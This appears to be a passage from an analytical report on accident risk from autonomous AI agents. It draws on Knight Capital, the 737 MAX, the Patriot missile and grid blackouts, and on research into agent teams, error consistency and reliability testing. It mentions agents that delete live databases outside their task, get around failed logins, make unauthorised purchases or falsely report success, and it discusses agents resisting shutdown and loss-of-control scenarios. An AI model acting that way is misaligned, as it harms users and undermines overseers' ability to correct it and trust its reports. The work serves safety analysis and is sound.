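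Knight's router split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to exchanges. Knight was adding code for a new trading programme, and the code reused a flag (a yes/no marker on an order) that had once activated a function called Power Peg. Knight had stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but left it on its servers. In 2005, it moved the counter that signalled to Power Peg when an order was complete, and did not retest the function. The technician who installed the new code missed one of the eight servers.

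| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| From 27 July | Knight installs the new code in stages, but one server keeps the old code |
| 8:01 a.m., 1 August | An internal system starts emailing staff about an error, "Power Peg disabled", and sends 97 such messages before the market opens |
| 9:30 a.m. | The market opens, and the eighth server sends orders without stopping |
| Next 45 minutes | Senior staff see large positions building up, and engineers try to repair the router while it is still trading |
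| About 10:15 a.m. | Knight stops the orders |

The router made 4 million trades from 212 customer orders, or nearly 19,000 per order. Knight lost over $460 million, an average of about $10 million a minute.

The error existed for up to five days before it did any harm, so Knight initially had a long time to correct it. Knight missed the error because nobody double-checked the installation and staff generally did not read the emails, which Knight had not designed as alerts. Once trading began, Knight had very little time to prevent a large loss. Its monitoring tool gave no automatic warnings, did not display the limits on each account, and lagged when trading was heavy.

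The unwanted positions built up in an account with a $2 million limit, but the limit could not stop the router. Knight ended up with about $6.65 billion in positions, counting both shares it had bought and shares it had sold without owning them. At the average rate, the positions passed $2 million in less than a second. Even an automatic stop set at 100 times the limit would have acted within a minute and a half.

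The attempted repair made the problem worse. Engineers removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working, but new orders still arrived with the reused flag, which then activated Power Peg on those servers too. They had rolled back the software but not the orders that depended on it. In the AgentRewind tests, restoring an agent's context without its files also produced worse results than letting the agent continue. Disconnecting the router would have been safer, but the SEC found that Knight had given its staff no clear guidance on when to do that.

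Knight paid $12 million to settle the case, without admitting or denying the findings. It was the SEC's first case under its rule on brokers' access to markets (SEC, 2013).

### The Boeing 737 MAX

Boeing gave the 737 MAX larger engines, which tended to push the nose up when the aircraft was flying at a steep angle to the oncoming air. To counter this, it added MCAS, a control function that pushed the nose down by tilting the horizontal stabiliser on the tail. MCAS acted without the pilots' approval and relied on a single sensor. On 29 October 2018, after that sensor gave false readings, Lion Air flight 610 crashed, killing all 189 people on board. The *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (2019) by KNKT, Indonesia's transport safety investigators, reconstructs what happened.

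On Lion Air Flight 610, an angle-of-attack sensor read about 21 degrees too high, most likely because a repair shop had miscalibrated it. MCAS, an automatic flight-control function, responded by pushing the nose down, and the pilots used switches on the control wheel to bring it back up. Each time they did, MCAS reset and could act again five seconds later. According to the NTSB's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019), MCAS acted more than 20 times in six minutes. The captain kept control for most of that time, then handed over without explaining how much correction the aircraft needed. The first officer corrected too little, and the repeated inputs added up until a pull of 103 pounds on the control column could not hold the aircraft's altitude.

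The crew received poor feedback throughout. The faulty sensor also set off a stall warning and made the two pilots' speed and altitude readings disagree, so the crew worked through a checklist for unreliable airspeed. The manuals did not mention MCAS. Boeing had meant every aircraft to have an alert that showed when the two sensors disagreed, but a software mistake had left it out of this one.

The crew of the aircraft's previous flight had faced the same fault and survived. They took 3 minutes and 40 seconds to understand it, then cut off the stabiliser's electric motor and flew on by hand. They left this out of the maintenance log, so the next crew did not learn of it. In its safety assessment, Boeing had assumed that pilots would begin to respond within three seconds and fully correct each unwanted movement, which would make repeated activation no worse than a single one. The NTSB found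 that Boeing had tested pilots' responses in a simulator without the other alarms that a bad sensor would set off.

The fault was rare. KNKT reports 25 false stall warnings, mostly from failed angle-of-attack sensors, in more than 240 million flight hours on 737s, or about one per ten million hours. The fault was dangerous because MCAS could not detect its own error, although a second sensor was available for comparison, and the pilots responded much more slowly than Boeing had assumed.

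Boeing had also raised the limit on how far the function could move the stabiliser per activation, from 0.6 degrees to 2.5 degrees at low speed. KNKT found that Boeing had not simulated a failure at the higher limit. The mismatch claim predicts danger when a system is allowed to do more but its means of recovery do not improve. The steady-rise claim also predicts more risk here, so the case does not distinguish between them. It is not a pure case of either, because KNKT lists nine contributing factors, including poor maintenance and poor coordination between the pilots.

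Instructions to pilots were a weak substitute for correcting a design flaw that every 737 MAX shared. Regulators had told pilots to switch off the electric trim motor if a faulty sensor reading triggered MCAS, the software that automatically pushed the nose down. On 10 March 2019, a faulty reading triggered MCAS on an Ethiopian Airlines flight. Flight data suggest that the crew switched off the motor, but the aircraft was still badly out of balance. The motor later appears to have been switched on again. MCAS then pushed the nose down once more, and the aircraft crashed, killing all 157 people on board.

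### Whether such accidents are inevitable

Perrow developed normal-accident theory after the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. *High reliability organizations* (2019) quotes the verdict on that accident: "The system caused the accident, not the operators". The theory concerns systems that combine tight coupling with interactive complexity, meaning that parts can affect each other outside the normal sequence of work. In such systems, several small failures can combine in a way nobody foresaw, and the result spreads before anyone understands it. Perrow called these accidents "normal" because they arise from the structure of the system, even if they are rare.

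Perrow also argued that no organisation can manage both tight coupling and complexity well. Tight coupling leaves no time for debate, so operators must follow central rules exactly. But they must also be free to improvise, because complexity produces situations that the rules do not cover. Extra safety devices may not solve the problem, because they add parts that can interact. According to *Normal Accidents* (2019), a summary by the US health-research agency AHRQ, the theory implies that a major accident becomes more likely over time whatever people do to prevent it.

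Research on high-reliability organisations suggests that small errors need not become large losses. In the mid-1980s, Todd La Porte and others at Berkeley began studying organisations that did dangerous work with few serious accidents, such as aircraft carriers and air traffic control centres. They found that some could switch between central control and local judgement. A carrier runs on strict procedures, for example, but any sailor on deck can stop a landing. Such organisations also practise constantly and treat small errors as warnings.

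A good safety record does not refute Perrow's theory, since a rare accident may not have happened yet. Air traffic control also has slack that a reactor lacks, because controllers can make aircraft wait. But the theory can become circular in the same way as the mismatch claim unless investigators measure complexity and coupling before an accident.

Knight's accident partly supports both sides. It resulted from an unlikely combination of old code, a reused flag, a moved counter and a missed server, as Perrow would expect. But the SEC concluded that a simple double-check of the installation could have prevented it, which is what researchers on high reliability would expect. The 737 MAX fits Perrow's theory less well, because one failed sensor led to danger through a sequence of events that engineers could have traced in advance.

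Designers also have some choice in how tightly a system is coupled. Railway loosened the coupling by delaying deletions for 48 hours, and Knight could have loosened it with an automatic stop. Perrow's argument is strongest where slack would defeat the system's purpose, as it would in much high-speed trading.

### Teams of agents

Dividing a job among several agents gives errors more ways to spread and can leave no agent responsible for the whole. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) gave the same jobs to a single agent and to a team of nine agents running on the same model. In the basic team, a manager divided the work among eight coders, who could not message each other.

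In one job, agents had to write a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost to $1,000 per patient. No program could do both on the data provided, so the agents had to choose between the goals, knowing that a missed case would be fatal.

With Claude Mythos Preview, the most capable model tested, the teams' programs caught a share of sepsis cases 59 percentage points lower than the single agents' programs did, which meant 16 or 17 more missed cases among the 28 test patients with sepsis. The gap was about 35 points for two other models and 5 points or less for the remaining two. On a second job, a news recommender that had to limit misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points. A firm therefore cannot use a team's result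 on one job to predict its result on another.

Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the sepsis gap to diffusion of responsibility, in which each member of a group leaves a problem to the others. They had a language model check the records of each run for whether any agent tested the finished program, discovered harm to patients, and tried to fix it. Across all five models, single agents caught 24 percentage points more cases than teams. Controlling for testing and discovery reduced the difference to 17 points, and also controlling for attempted fixes reduced it to 4. Teams therefore seem to have lost more by not trying to fix known problems than by failing to notice them.

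This analysis is correlational, and the same behaviours explained the gap less well on the news task. No program could meet both goals, so choosing lower costs over more detected cases is not strictly an error. The experiment is better evidence about whether agents take responsibility for safety than about their recovery rate r.

The table shows how much some changes improved the teams' sepsis programs, averaged across the models.

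| Change to the basic team | Extra sepsis cases caught (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Group chat | 13 (not statistically significant) |
| Written safety specification from the manager | 15 |
| One coder as safety lead | 26 |
| Safety specification and safety lead | 32 |

Having agents review each other's work did not reliably close the gap, even when their instructions emphasised safety. Telling every coder that they were personally responsible for the whole program's safety did not reliably close it either, although shared responsibility seems to work on aircraft carriers. The safety lead had a duty to check the whole program and permission to change any part of it. The specification worked differently, apparently by making each coder more cautious. Combining the safety lead with the specification was the most reliable remedy on both programming jobs, though it only partly closed the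 gap for one model on the news task.

All the models were from Anthropic's Claude family, so the results may not apply to other models. A safety lead that runs on the same model as its team may also miss the same problems the team misses.

### Five settings compared

The ratings below are judgements about typical setups in which an agent acts without approval. "High" means the property is a serious problem. The ratings for customer email and medical dosing are based on reasoning, not accident records.

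| Setting | Irreversible actions | Short recovery window | Poor feedback | Tight coupling | Wide access | Many copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code in a sandbox (an isolated test area) | Low | Low | Low | Low | Low | Medium |
| Customer email | High | High | High | Low | Medium | Medium |
| Live database with daily backups | Medium | Medium | High | High | High | Medium |
| Share trading | High | High | Medium | High | High | High |
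| Medical dosing | High | High | High | Medium | Low | High |

The ratings should not be added up, because one property can limit the harm from another. For example, many copies of a coding agent may share a flaw, but the flaw does little damage while they all work in sandboxes.

To illustrate the ratings, we assume that the agent can change any table in the live database but cannot reach the backups, which are in a separate account. Irreversibility is medium because a backup can restore most of the data but not changes made since the last copy. The recovery window is also medium because it ranges from almost no time, for a deletion that stops the business at once, to days, for a wrong address that nobody has used yet.

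Feedback is poor because a database usually reports success after a valid command, even one that changes the wrong records. Coupling is high because websites, payment systems and other programs read the new data immediately and act on it. Access is high by assumption. The rating for copies is medium because many firms use the same few models and may see the same mistakes, but their databases are separate and unlikely to fail together.

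The firm could improve several of these ratings without changing the agent. A login that can change only the tables a task requires would lower the rating for access. A snapshot before each change would make deletions easier to reverse. Neither measure would undo a payment that another program had already made using the wrong data.

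## Whether such failures can become catastrophic

The accidents described so far cost companies a great deal of money or killed up to a few hundred people, but the institutions around them survived. Markets kept trading after Knight Capital's losses, and regulators grounded the 737 MAX until Boeing had changed it. The argument that such failures could become a catastrophe for a whole country, or for humanity, has four premises:

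1. Institutions give error-prone systems authority over critical functions, such as weapons or electricity.
2. The systems' errors occur together or spread.
3. Neither the systems nor the people around them recover in time.
4. The harm exceeds what institutions can absorb.

All four premises have to be true of the same event. An accident can be strong evidence for one premise and none for the others.

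### Authority over weapons: the Patriot losses of 2003

The Patriot is a US Army air-defence system that detects and identifies targets by radar. Its manufacturer describes it as automated with a human override, according to Brookings' *Understanding the errors introduced by military AI applications*. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriots appear to have shot down nine Iraqi missiles, but they also shot down a British and an American jet, killing three aircrew. Fox News' *Patriot Missile Problems Caused Friendly Fire Deaths* reports that a Patriot mistakenly tracked another American fighter, whose pilot responded by bombing a radar. By Breaking Defense's count, two of 11 launches hit allied aircraft.

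The Patriot crew that shot down the British Tornado had about 60 seconds to decide whether to fire, according to The Times' *Tornado crew shot down after friend or foe system failed* (2004). John Hawley, an Army psychologist who worked on Patriot for decades, wrote that such a system with a poorly trained crew is "a de facto fully automated system". SpaceNews reported that the Defense Science Board, which advises the US defence secretary, concluded that the Patriots had too much autonomy. The board also blamed poor identification equipment and the failure to combine data from different sensors.

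According to Aerospace Daily & Defense Report, US Central Command, which ran the war, instead attributed the Tornado's loss to a fault in the device that should have identified it as friendly, and found that the crew that fired had followed procedure. *Machine Failing* (2024) traces the losses to a disconnect between the Army and its software contractors. These explanations are compatible, because the identification equipment could fail and the crew's procedures still allowed them to fire.

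This case suggests that institutions can fail to be cautious even where the stakes are high, which makes the first premise more plausible. Caution would have carried little risk, because the US and Britain controlled the skies and almost any aircraft was friendly, as Philip Coyle, a former head of weapons testing at the Pentagon, told the Los Angeles Times. The Army had also had warning of the identification problem. Arms Control Wonk's *Patriot Performance in Iraq* reports that the Board called the problem "not exactly a surprise" and was puzzled that nobody had properly fixed it.

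The Patriot losses show that a military can give a fallible system too much authority over lethal force, but not that it would let an AI agent start a war. The argument that it would relies on forecasts. For example, Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, expect economic and strategic pressure to bring AI into more critical work.

### Errors that spread: power grids

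A power grid is a good test of the second premise because so much else depends on it. Electricity supports communications, which support finance, deliveries and emergency services. Sienicki and Sienicki cite mathematical models in which networks that depend on each other collapse more easily than they would separately. A failure can also obstruct its own repair, for instance when a power cut disables the phones engineers need to coordinate their work.

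The August 2003 blackout in the United States and Canada shows how far a failure can spread. Alarm software at an Ohio utility stopped working, and the operators did not realise they were no longer receiving warnings. Nearly two hours later, a series of line failures cut power to about 50 million people. The official investigation cited estimates that the blackout cost the United States $4 billion to $10 billion. The software had no authority to act, so this was a failure of feedback rather than of granted autonomy.

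Sienicki and Sienicki stress that connections between systems do not guarantee that a failure will spread. Backup supplies, independent operators and emergency procedures can stop it. In the 2003 blackout, much of the surrounding grid kept running, and most customers had power again within days. Stix and colleagues consider blackouts caused by AI, but these are hypothetical scenarios from other people's work.

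### The Hot Mess of AI

Errors can also occur together because many copies of a model share a flaw. How likely this is depends partly on whether a model makes the same mistake each time it meets the same task. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, measured this by splitting a model's error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is the part of a model's error that stays the same across attempts, and variance is the part that changes. If a model gives the same wrong answer 30 times out of 30, its error is all bias. Hägele and colleagues call variance's share of the total error "error-incoherence", which ranges from 0 (every error is consistent) to 1 (every error is inconsistent).

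The models tested were Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family, all available by mid-2025. The tasks included science and general-knowledge questions, questions about AI safety, and 500 programming tasks. Each model generally attempted each task at least 30 times. The more a model reasoned or acted, the larger the share of its error that came from variance.

Long tasks also tend to be harder, so Hägele and colleagues compared attempts at the same task. They divided each model's attempts into those longer than its median for that task and those shorter. The longer attempts were about as accurate as the shorter ones, but their errors were substantially less consistent.

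The results for model size were mixed. Larger Qwen3 models made more consistent errors on easy questions and less consistent ones on the hardest, though the second trend was noisy. In a separate test, models with 47,000 to 5 million parameters learned to imitate a step-by-step search for the lowest point of a mathematical function. As these models got larger, their bias fell faster than their variance, so they improved more at aiming for the right point than at reaching it reliably.

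Averaging several answers reduces variance. Averaging 32 answers from o4-mini should cut the variance to about a thirty-second, and the measurements followed this pattern. But an agent can't average over repeated attempts at an action such as deleting a database, because the first deletion already takes effect.

Hägele and colleagues conclude that future failures may look more like industrial accidents than like an AI pursuing the wrong goal. Their summary of the paper gives the example of an AI that is supposed to run a nuclear plant but gets distracted reading French poetry, and the plant melts down.

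### What the measure can and cannot support

RobertM's *Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case* objects that error-incoherence has little to do with ordinary coherence. It measures the mix of errors, not their number, so a dangerously capable system that rarely failed could still score close to 1.

The formula for the programming tasks shows how strong this objection is. If an agent's code passes a particular test with probability p, its error on that test is 1 − p, its squared bias is (1 − p)², and its variance is p(1 − p). Error-incoherence is variance's share of the error, which here equals p, so on a single test a higher error-incoherence means only that the agent passes more often. An agent that passes the test 90% of the time has an error-incoherence of 0.9, and one that passes 10% of the time has 0.1.

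This does not explain away the result for longer tasks, since we would expect harder tasks to lower p. But it does make a high score weak evidence that a system is a mess. In replies to the post, the paper's authors accepted that some of their wording had overstated the implications and revised their summary, but they defended the finding about task length as extremely robust.

A second post, *Another short critique of the Anthropic hot mess paper*, accepts the correlation but questions its cause. A longer chain of reasoning can make more of the possible answers look plausible, so the inconsistency might come from the questions rather than the models.

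If the finding does hold for agents at work, it weakens the second premise, because a thousand copies whose errors vary from run to run are unlikely to make the same mistake on the same day. But "industrial accident" is a misleading name for such failures, since some of the worst accidents with automation have come from bias. On the 737 MAX, MCAS responded to a false sensor reading in the same way every time, and Knight's router was just as consistent.

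### Recovery that fails, and recovery that works too well

One reply to the third premise is that systems unable to correct themselves fail too early to do much harm. An agent that has a 1% chance of error at each step and never recovers would finish a 1,000-step task about once in 23,000 attempts. Its failures would be frequent and visible, and people would learn from them while the damage was still small. Stix and colleagues likewise suggest that some minor incidents may be "canaries in the coal mine".

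This is reassuring about harm that takes a long plan, but much less so about harm that takes one action. The agent at PocketOS deleted a live database with a single request. Many agents also report success after a mistake, so their failures are not always visible. Even when there is a warning, people do not always act on it. After a Patriot shot down the Tornado in March 2003, another shot down the American jet in April. Regulators grounded the 737 MAX worldwide only after its second crash.

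A different view places the extreme risk in systems that recover well. If the same agent repaired 90% of its errors, it would finish the 1,000-step task 37% of the time. It would be far more useful, but also far more capable of carrying out a harmful plan. Sienicki and Sienicki list "strategic competence" among the properties that could make an autonomous system dangerous, and define it partly as the ability to revise plans and adapt when initial actions fail. A system that uses this ability to recover from a crashed program could also use it to resist an engineer's attempt to shut it down.

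The PocketOS agent showed a mild version of this problem when it got around its failed login. No one was trying to stop it, so it was not resisting human control. But an agent trained to overcome every obstacle may not distinguish a fault from a deliberate restriction.

Better self-recovery could therefore reduce losses from AI accidents but raise the risk of an agent that nobody could stop. Suppose it cuts a country's accident losses from $100 million to $20 million a year. If an unstoppable agent would do $1 trillion of damage, an extra chance of one in 12,500 a year would cancel the $80 million saving. These figures are invented, and nobody has measured the real trade-off. Sienicki and Sienicki point out that resisting intervention is useful only for some objectives in some environments, and that a trained system may not act on that incentive even where it exists.

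The trade-off is also partly avoidable. A backup that only a separate account can restore reduces the harm from accidents without making the agent better at evading people.

These views differ from that of Hägele and colleagues mostly on whether the remaining failures of very capable agents will be consistent. An agent that fails inconsistently is unlikely to keep working towards the same harmful end, but if its failures are consistent, good recovery will help it reach that end. Experiments on question answering and short programming tasks cannot settle this, and Hägele and colleagues say that their method needs tasks with a clearly defined right answer.

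### How far an unrecovered accident can go

Stix and colleagues offer a scale for the fourth premise. They reviewed 130 works on the risks of AI and found 40 scenarios in which people lose control of an AI system. Only 12 were concrete enough to estimate the economic damage, and the estimates ranged from $30 billion to $550 trillion. They then defined three degrees of severity.

| Degree | Meaning | Concrete scenarios |
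|---|---|---|
| Deviation | Limited harm that is easy to contain, below about $1.4 billion | 0 |
| Bounded loss of control | Great damage that is difficult and perhaps very costly to contain, but can be contained | 8 |
| Strict loss of control | Permanent harm to all of humanity, such as extinction | 4 |

They class an AI agent's deletion of a company's database and an unauthorised purchase by OpenAI's agent Operator as deviations. All the accidents with software agents described earlier would also count as deviations.

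The $1.4 billion threshold comes from a 2011 US government assessment of national risks, adjusted for inflation. It is the highest of several in that assessment, which used $100 million for floods and for cyberattacks on physical infrastructure. Knight's loss of over $460 million falls between these two figures. The 2003 blackout was well above both. Although nobody lost control of an AI in the blackout, it shows that a failure involving quite simple software has already caused damage on the scale of a bounded loss of control.

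Stix and colleagues intended to measure severity and persistence (how hard it is to interrupt the harm) separately, but used the same estimate of economic damage for both. A brief disaster and a slow one that nobody can stop therefore get the same position on their scale if they do the same economic damage. This weakness matters for accidents because the scale can't show how much of the damage came from failed recovery.

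The record so far suggests that institutions can absorb such shocks. In 1988 the US warship *Vincennes* mistakenly shot down an Iranian airliner, killing all 290 people on board, and no wider war followed. A false alarm in nuclear command would be much harder to handle, because leaders might have only minutes to recognise the error and could not recall a missile once launched. Institutions may also cope less well if the accident disables what they need to respond. Sienicki and Sienicki warn that safeguards that look separate can fail together when they rely on the same communications or infrastructure.

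Stix and colleagues are more pessimistic about the long run. They argue that society will probably reach a "state of vulnerability", in which AI systems have enough access and ability to cause a loss of control once something triggers it. The trigger could be a system pursuing the wrong goal or an ordinary malfunction, so giving AI systems the right goals would not be enough to prevent a loss of control. Their argument is theoretical, and they give no probabilities.

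### What extinction would require in addition

Even a catastrophe on the scale of a whole civilisation might leave survivors who could rebuild. Sienicki and Sienicki therefore treat three permanent outcomes separately: human extinction, a collapse from which civilisation can never recover, and the permanent loss of people's influence over their future. They write the total probability of these outcomes as

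P(E) = P(C) × (1 − Q) + P(E without C)

- E is any of the three permanent outcomes.
- C is a catastrophe on the scale of civilisation in which AI plays a part.
- Q is the probability of avoiding all three outcomes if that catastrophe happens.

For example, if C had a probability of 1% and Q were 99%, the first term would be one in 10,000. Sienicki and Sienicki give no estimates of their own.

For an accident to cause extinction, however large the initial failure, the harm would have to reach people who live far apart and depend on infrastructure to very different degrees. Attempts to stop it would have to fail everywhere, and survivors would have to be unable to adapt. For a collapse to be irreversible, something would have to prevent society from ever recovering, not just from recovering by some date. None of the accidents described here comes close to meeting these conditions, and neither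 the Patriot losses nor the 2003 blackout suggests a mechanism that would.

The last term of the formula can apply without an accident. People might hand over more and more decisions to systems that seem more reliable than humans, until they could no longer take back control. Sienicki and Sienicki stress that delegation alone does not lead to this, because people can keep the power to revise the arrangement. But good self-recovery would give people more reason to delegate by making the systems more reliable.

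## Finding the dangerous range before an accident and setting limits

People who decide how much to delegate to an agent can learn before an accident whether they could recover from its errors, because most of the factors in the loss formula can be measured in advance. Testing the mismatch claim also requires these measurements. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (Pan, Hong and Xie, 2026) shows how to apply methods that engineers developed for ordinary machines, such as deliberate fault testing and records of repair times, to AI agents.

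### A procedure in five steps

1. List the agent's possible actions by reversibility and recovery window. The list should cover everything the agent's login allows, because the PocketOS agent did its damage with an action that was no part of its task.
2. Insert faults and measure self-recovery separately for each type of error.
3. Plant failures in ordinary work and measure how often supervisors correct them within the recovery window.
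4. Rehearse restoration from the real backups, with the staff who would have to do it.
5. Add up the time needed to notice, diagnose and repair each type of error, and compare the total with the recovery window.

The choice of faults in step 2 strongly affects the result. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave 15 models general research tasks and simulated customer-service work, and made tools fail with a probability of 20%. Most models did almost as well as without the faults. They had more trouble when the researchers reworded the instructions. But a failed tool usually returns an error message, which makes recovery much easier. Pan and colleagues therefore list three kinds of fault to insert: crashes, omissions and wrong values. Unlike a crash, a tool that returns a plausible but wrong number tests whether the agent checks its information.

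The best failures to plant in step 3 are those the agent failed to fix in step 2, because these are the ones that would reach a supervisor in practice, and they may be harder to spot than the average error. The test system has to stop the planted action from taking effect, and it should record whether the supervisor noticed and how long they took. Airports run similar tests by projecting images of fake weapons into X-ray scans of luggage. Supervisors who know about the tests may pay more attention, in which case the measured miss probability holds only while the tests continue.

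### An agent that maintains a live database

Suppose an agent maintains the database behind an online shop. It corrects records, changes the structure of tables and deletes old data. It cannot reach the nightly backups, which are in a separate account. The database service can undo a deletion within five minutes. After that, the shop can only restore last night's copy, and it loses the day's orders. The figures in the table are invented.

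| | Correcting records | Changing table structure | Deleting data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actions per month (n) | 2,000 | 50 | 20 |
| Error rate (e) | 1% | 4% | 1% |
| Errors the agent repairs itself (r) | 60% | 50% | 0% |
| Recovery window | 24 hours | 1 hour | 5 minutes |
| Median response time in drills | 3 hours | 50 minutes | 45 minutes |
| Drills that overran the window (m) | 25% | 40% | 90% |
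| Loss per uncorrected error (L) | $100 | $2,000 | $50,000 |
| Expected loss per month | $200 | $800 | $9,000 |

Deletions make up about 1% of the agent's actions but 90% of its expected monthly loss of $10,000. Closer attention would help little. If a supervisor in a typical deletion drill takes 20 minutes to notice the error, 10 to diagnose it and 15 to repair it, one who noticed twice as fast would still need 35 minutes, seven times the recovery window.

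The next table shows the total expected loss after one change at a time.

| Change | Expected loss per month |
|---|---|
| None | $10,000 |
| The agent repairs 90% of its errors in records, up from 60% | $9,850 |
| A person approves each deletion and blocks 14% of the mistaken ones | $8,740 |
| A better model makes half as many errors of every kind | $5,000 |
| A person does the deletions, with an error rate of 0.2% | $2,800 |
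| Deleted data stay recoverable for a week, so m for deletions falls to 5% | $1,500 |

The 14% is the share of dangerous commands that Anthropic's testers blocked in the experiment described earlier. A more careful reviewer would make approval more worthwhile, but would have to block about 94% of mistaken deletions to match the week's delay.

The delay cuts the loss most. It does better even than taking deletions away from the agent altogether, because people also delete the wrong things. The $50,000 figure is a guess, but the delay remains the best of these changes as long as a lost deletion costs more than $6,250, the point at which halving all errors does equally well. The comparison leaves out the cost of storage and of the outage while staff restore the data. A shop with a legal duty to erase customers' data promptly might also have to keep the delay short.

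Once the delay is in place, changes to table structure cause more than half of the remaining loss. The owner would then have to repeat the comparison, and the best next step might be different, such as testing each structural change on a copy of the database.

### Why average scores mislead

Suppose the shop's owner had measured only averages. Across all 22.2 errors a month, the agent repairs 59%, and staff fail to correct 28% of the rest in time. The average error would cost $721 if nobody corrected it. Multiplying these figures gives an expected loss of about $1,860 a month, less than a fifth of the true figure. This estimate is too low because the most expensive errors are also the ones the agent and its supervisors are least likely to correct.

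Rabanser and colleagues leave safety out of their overall reliability score for a similar reason. An agent that behaves safely 99% of the time and causes a catastrophe the other 1% would get an excellent average. They separately report how often an agent breaks a rule and how severe the violations are. They also found that overall reliability improved only slightly over 24 months of model releases, while accuracy rose much more.

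Average accuracy also doesn't show how often an agent fails at something it can usually do. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people find easy. In one, the model sees a picture of coffee mugs and must say how many at the front have no steam rising from them. The questions form 136 groups, each with an original and three close variants. Each model answered every question six times, and the researchers used the results to calculate the chance that it would answer all four questions in a group correctly four times out of four, for 16 correct answers in all.

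The five best models answered 96% to 98% of questions correctly on a single try. When all 16 answers in a group had to be right, their average fell to 86%. Small differences in accuracy also became large. Claude Opus 5.5 was 6.6 percentage points behind GPT-6.2 Astra on single tries and 29.4 points behind on whole groups.

GPT-6.2 Astra got 92.4% of groups entirely right. If its errors had been spread at random, it would have got only about 70%. It did better because it failed a few questions nearly every time and rarely failed the others. An owner can find consistent failures with a few tests and keep the agent away from those tasks. Across all the models, though, only about half of the shortfall came from questions a model always got wrong. The rest came from questions it got wrong only some of the time, which a short test can easily miss.

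The overall score is also a poor measure of reliability on any particular job. Gemini 4 Carbon got all 16 answers right in 97.5% of the groups on mathematics and rule-following, 69.9% of those on vision, and 80.5% overall. The overall figure understates the reliability of an agent that handles only text in a database and overstates that of one that reads scanned invoices.

These results do not show that people would be more dependable. Kelly and colleagues kept a group only if at least three of four people solved its original question, and even on those questions people were right 90.8% of the time, less often than the best models. Nobody measured how consistent people were over 16 answers. The researchers also chose questions that some model had already failed, so the error rates do not apply to everyday work. Because the models gave single answers without tools, the test measures how often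 they make errors, not whether an agent would notice and repair them.

### How many trials it takes to rule out a rare failure

Consistency tests can reveal failures that happen once in 20 tries, but many serious failures are much rarer. Suppose an agent completes n independent trials without a failure. The highest failure rate p that is still compatible with this record at 95% confidence satisfies

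(1 − p)^n = 0.05

An agent that fails once in 100 tries would still get through 300 trials without a failure about 5% of the time, so 300 clean trials can rule out only failure rates above about 1% with 95% confidence. Dividing three by the number of clean trials gives this limit approximately. Ruling out a failure rate above 0.1% therefore takes about 3,000 clean trials, and ruling out one above 0.01% takes about 30,000. If the agent fails once, showing that its failure rate is below 1% takes about 470 trials instead of 300.

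The shop's agent makes 20 deletions a month and gets 1% of them wrong. A three-month pilot would cover 60 deletions, with a 55% chance of no mistakes. A pilot with no mistakes would rule out only error rates above about 5%, but the owner might conclude from it that the agent never deletes the wrong data. At this pace, ruling out a rate above 0.1% would take more than 12 years.

Simulated tests are much faster, but the trials must be independent and resemble real work. If success depends entirely on the task, ten attempts at each of 30 tasks provide no more evidence than 30 trials, and the upper limit is nearly 10%. The evidence also goes out of date. Pan and colleagues argue that any change to the model, its instructions or its tools may invalidate earlier results, so the owner has to retest whatever the change affects. If the supplier updates the model every month, an agent may never complete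 3,000 trials on one version.

Testing a safeguard is often easier than proving that an agent hardly ever fails. Suppose the agent makes no mistaken deletions in 300 trials and staff restore the data in all 20 drills. The 95% upper confidence limits are about 1% for a mistaken deletion and 14% for a failed restoration. If the two kinds of failure are independent, the chance per trial of a mistaken deletion that staff can't reverse is below about 0.14%, with at least 90% confidence. Showing the same limit by testing only the agent would take more than 1,600 trials without a mistaken deletion. The calculation fails if one cause can produce both failures, for example if the agent's login also allows it to delete the backup.

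### Stopping short of full autonomy

Owners and lawmakers often have to set limits before anyone has made such measurements. Mitchell and colleagues recommend that nobody build fully autonomous agents, which they define as systems that can write and run their own code "beyond predefined constraints". They want developers to keep people in control through reliable ways to override an agent and methods for verifying that it stays within its limits. Their recommendation depends on the claim that risk rises steadily with autonomy, since they treat full autonomy as the most dangerous level in every setting.

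Their best argument is that an agent that writes new code can do things no developer anticipated. At the lower levels of their scale, developers control which code an agent can use, so they can block a dangerous function in advance. Unanticipated actions would also undermine the procedure above, which starts with a list of the agent's possible actions.

Mitchell and colleagues also point to a false alarm in 1980, when computers indicated that more than 2,000 Soviet missiles were heading for North America. Bomber crews rushed to their stations before people compared different warning systems and discovered the error. The case strongly supports keeping a person involved in decisions about irreversible actions. But people caught this error because they had independent information and enough time to use it, which someone approving an agent's commands often lacks.

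A ban would be hard to apply because the definition doesn't make clear whether a sandbox counts as a predefined constraint. Many coding agents write and run new code inside a sandbox that limits which files and networks they can reach. If the sandbox counts, the ban would allow these agents and forbid very little in common use. If it doesn't, the ban would forbid a large and popular class of software, including versions that can damage only a disposable copy of a project. Sandboxing also partly answers the argument about foresight, because an agent's owner can list the systems its login can change, even though nobody can list every program it might write.

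Supporters of full autonomy expect large benefits from it, such as economic growth and help with problems like climate change. Mitchell and colleagues reply that people should keep some control over even a very capable system, and say they found no clear benefit from removing that control completely. They compare benefits and risks without numbers, so their comparison can't show how much benefit would justify a given risk.

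### Limiting access

A less drastic policy lets agents act alone but restricts what they can reach. Security engineers call this the principle of least privilege, which gives a program only the access its current task requires. Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority recommends it in its framework for AI agents, and Chinese authorities have given similar advice. Neither country's guidance on this is binding. Pan and colleagues suggest specifying an agent's work as carefully as a junior operator's while restricting its authority "as if it were an untrusted service account".

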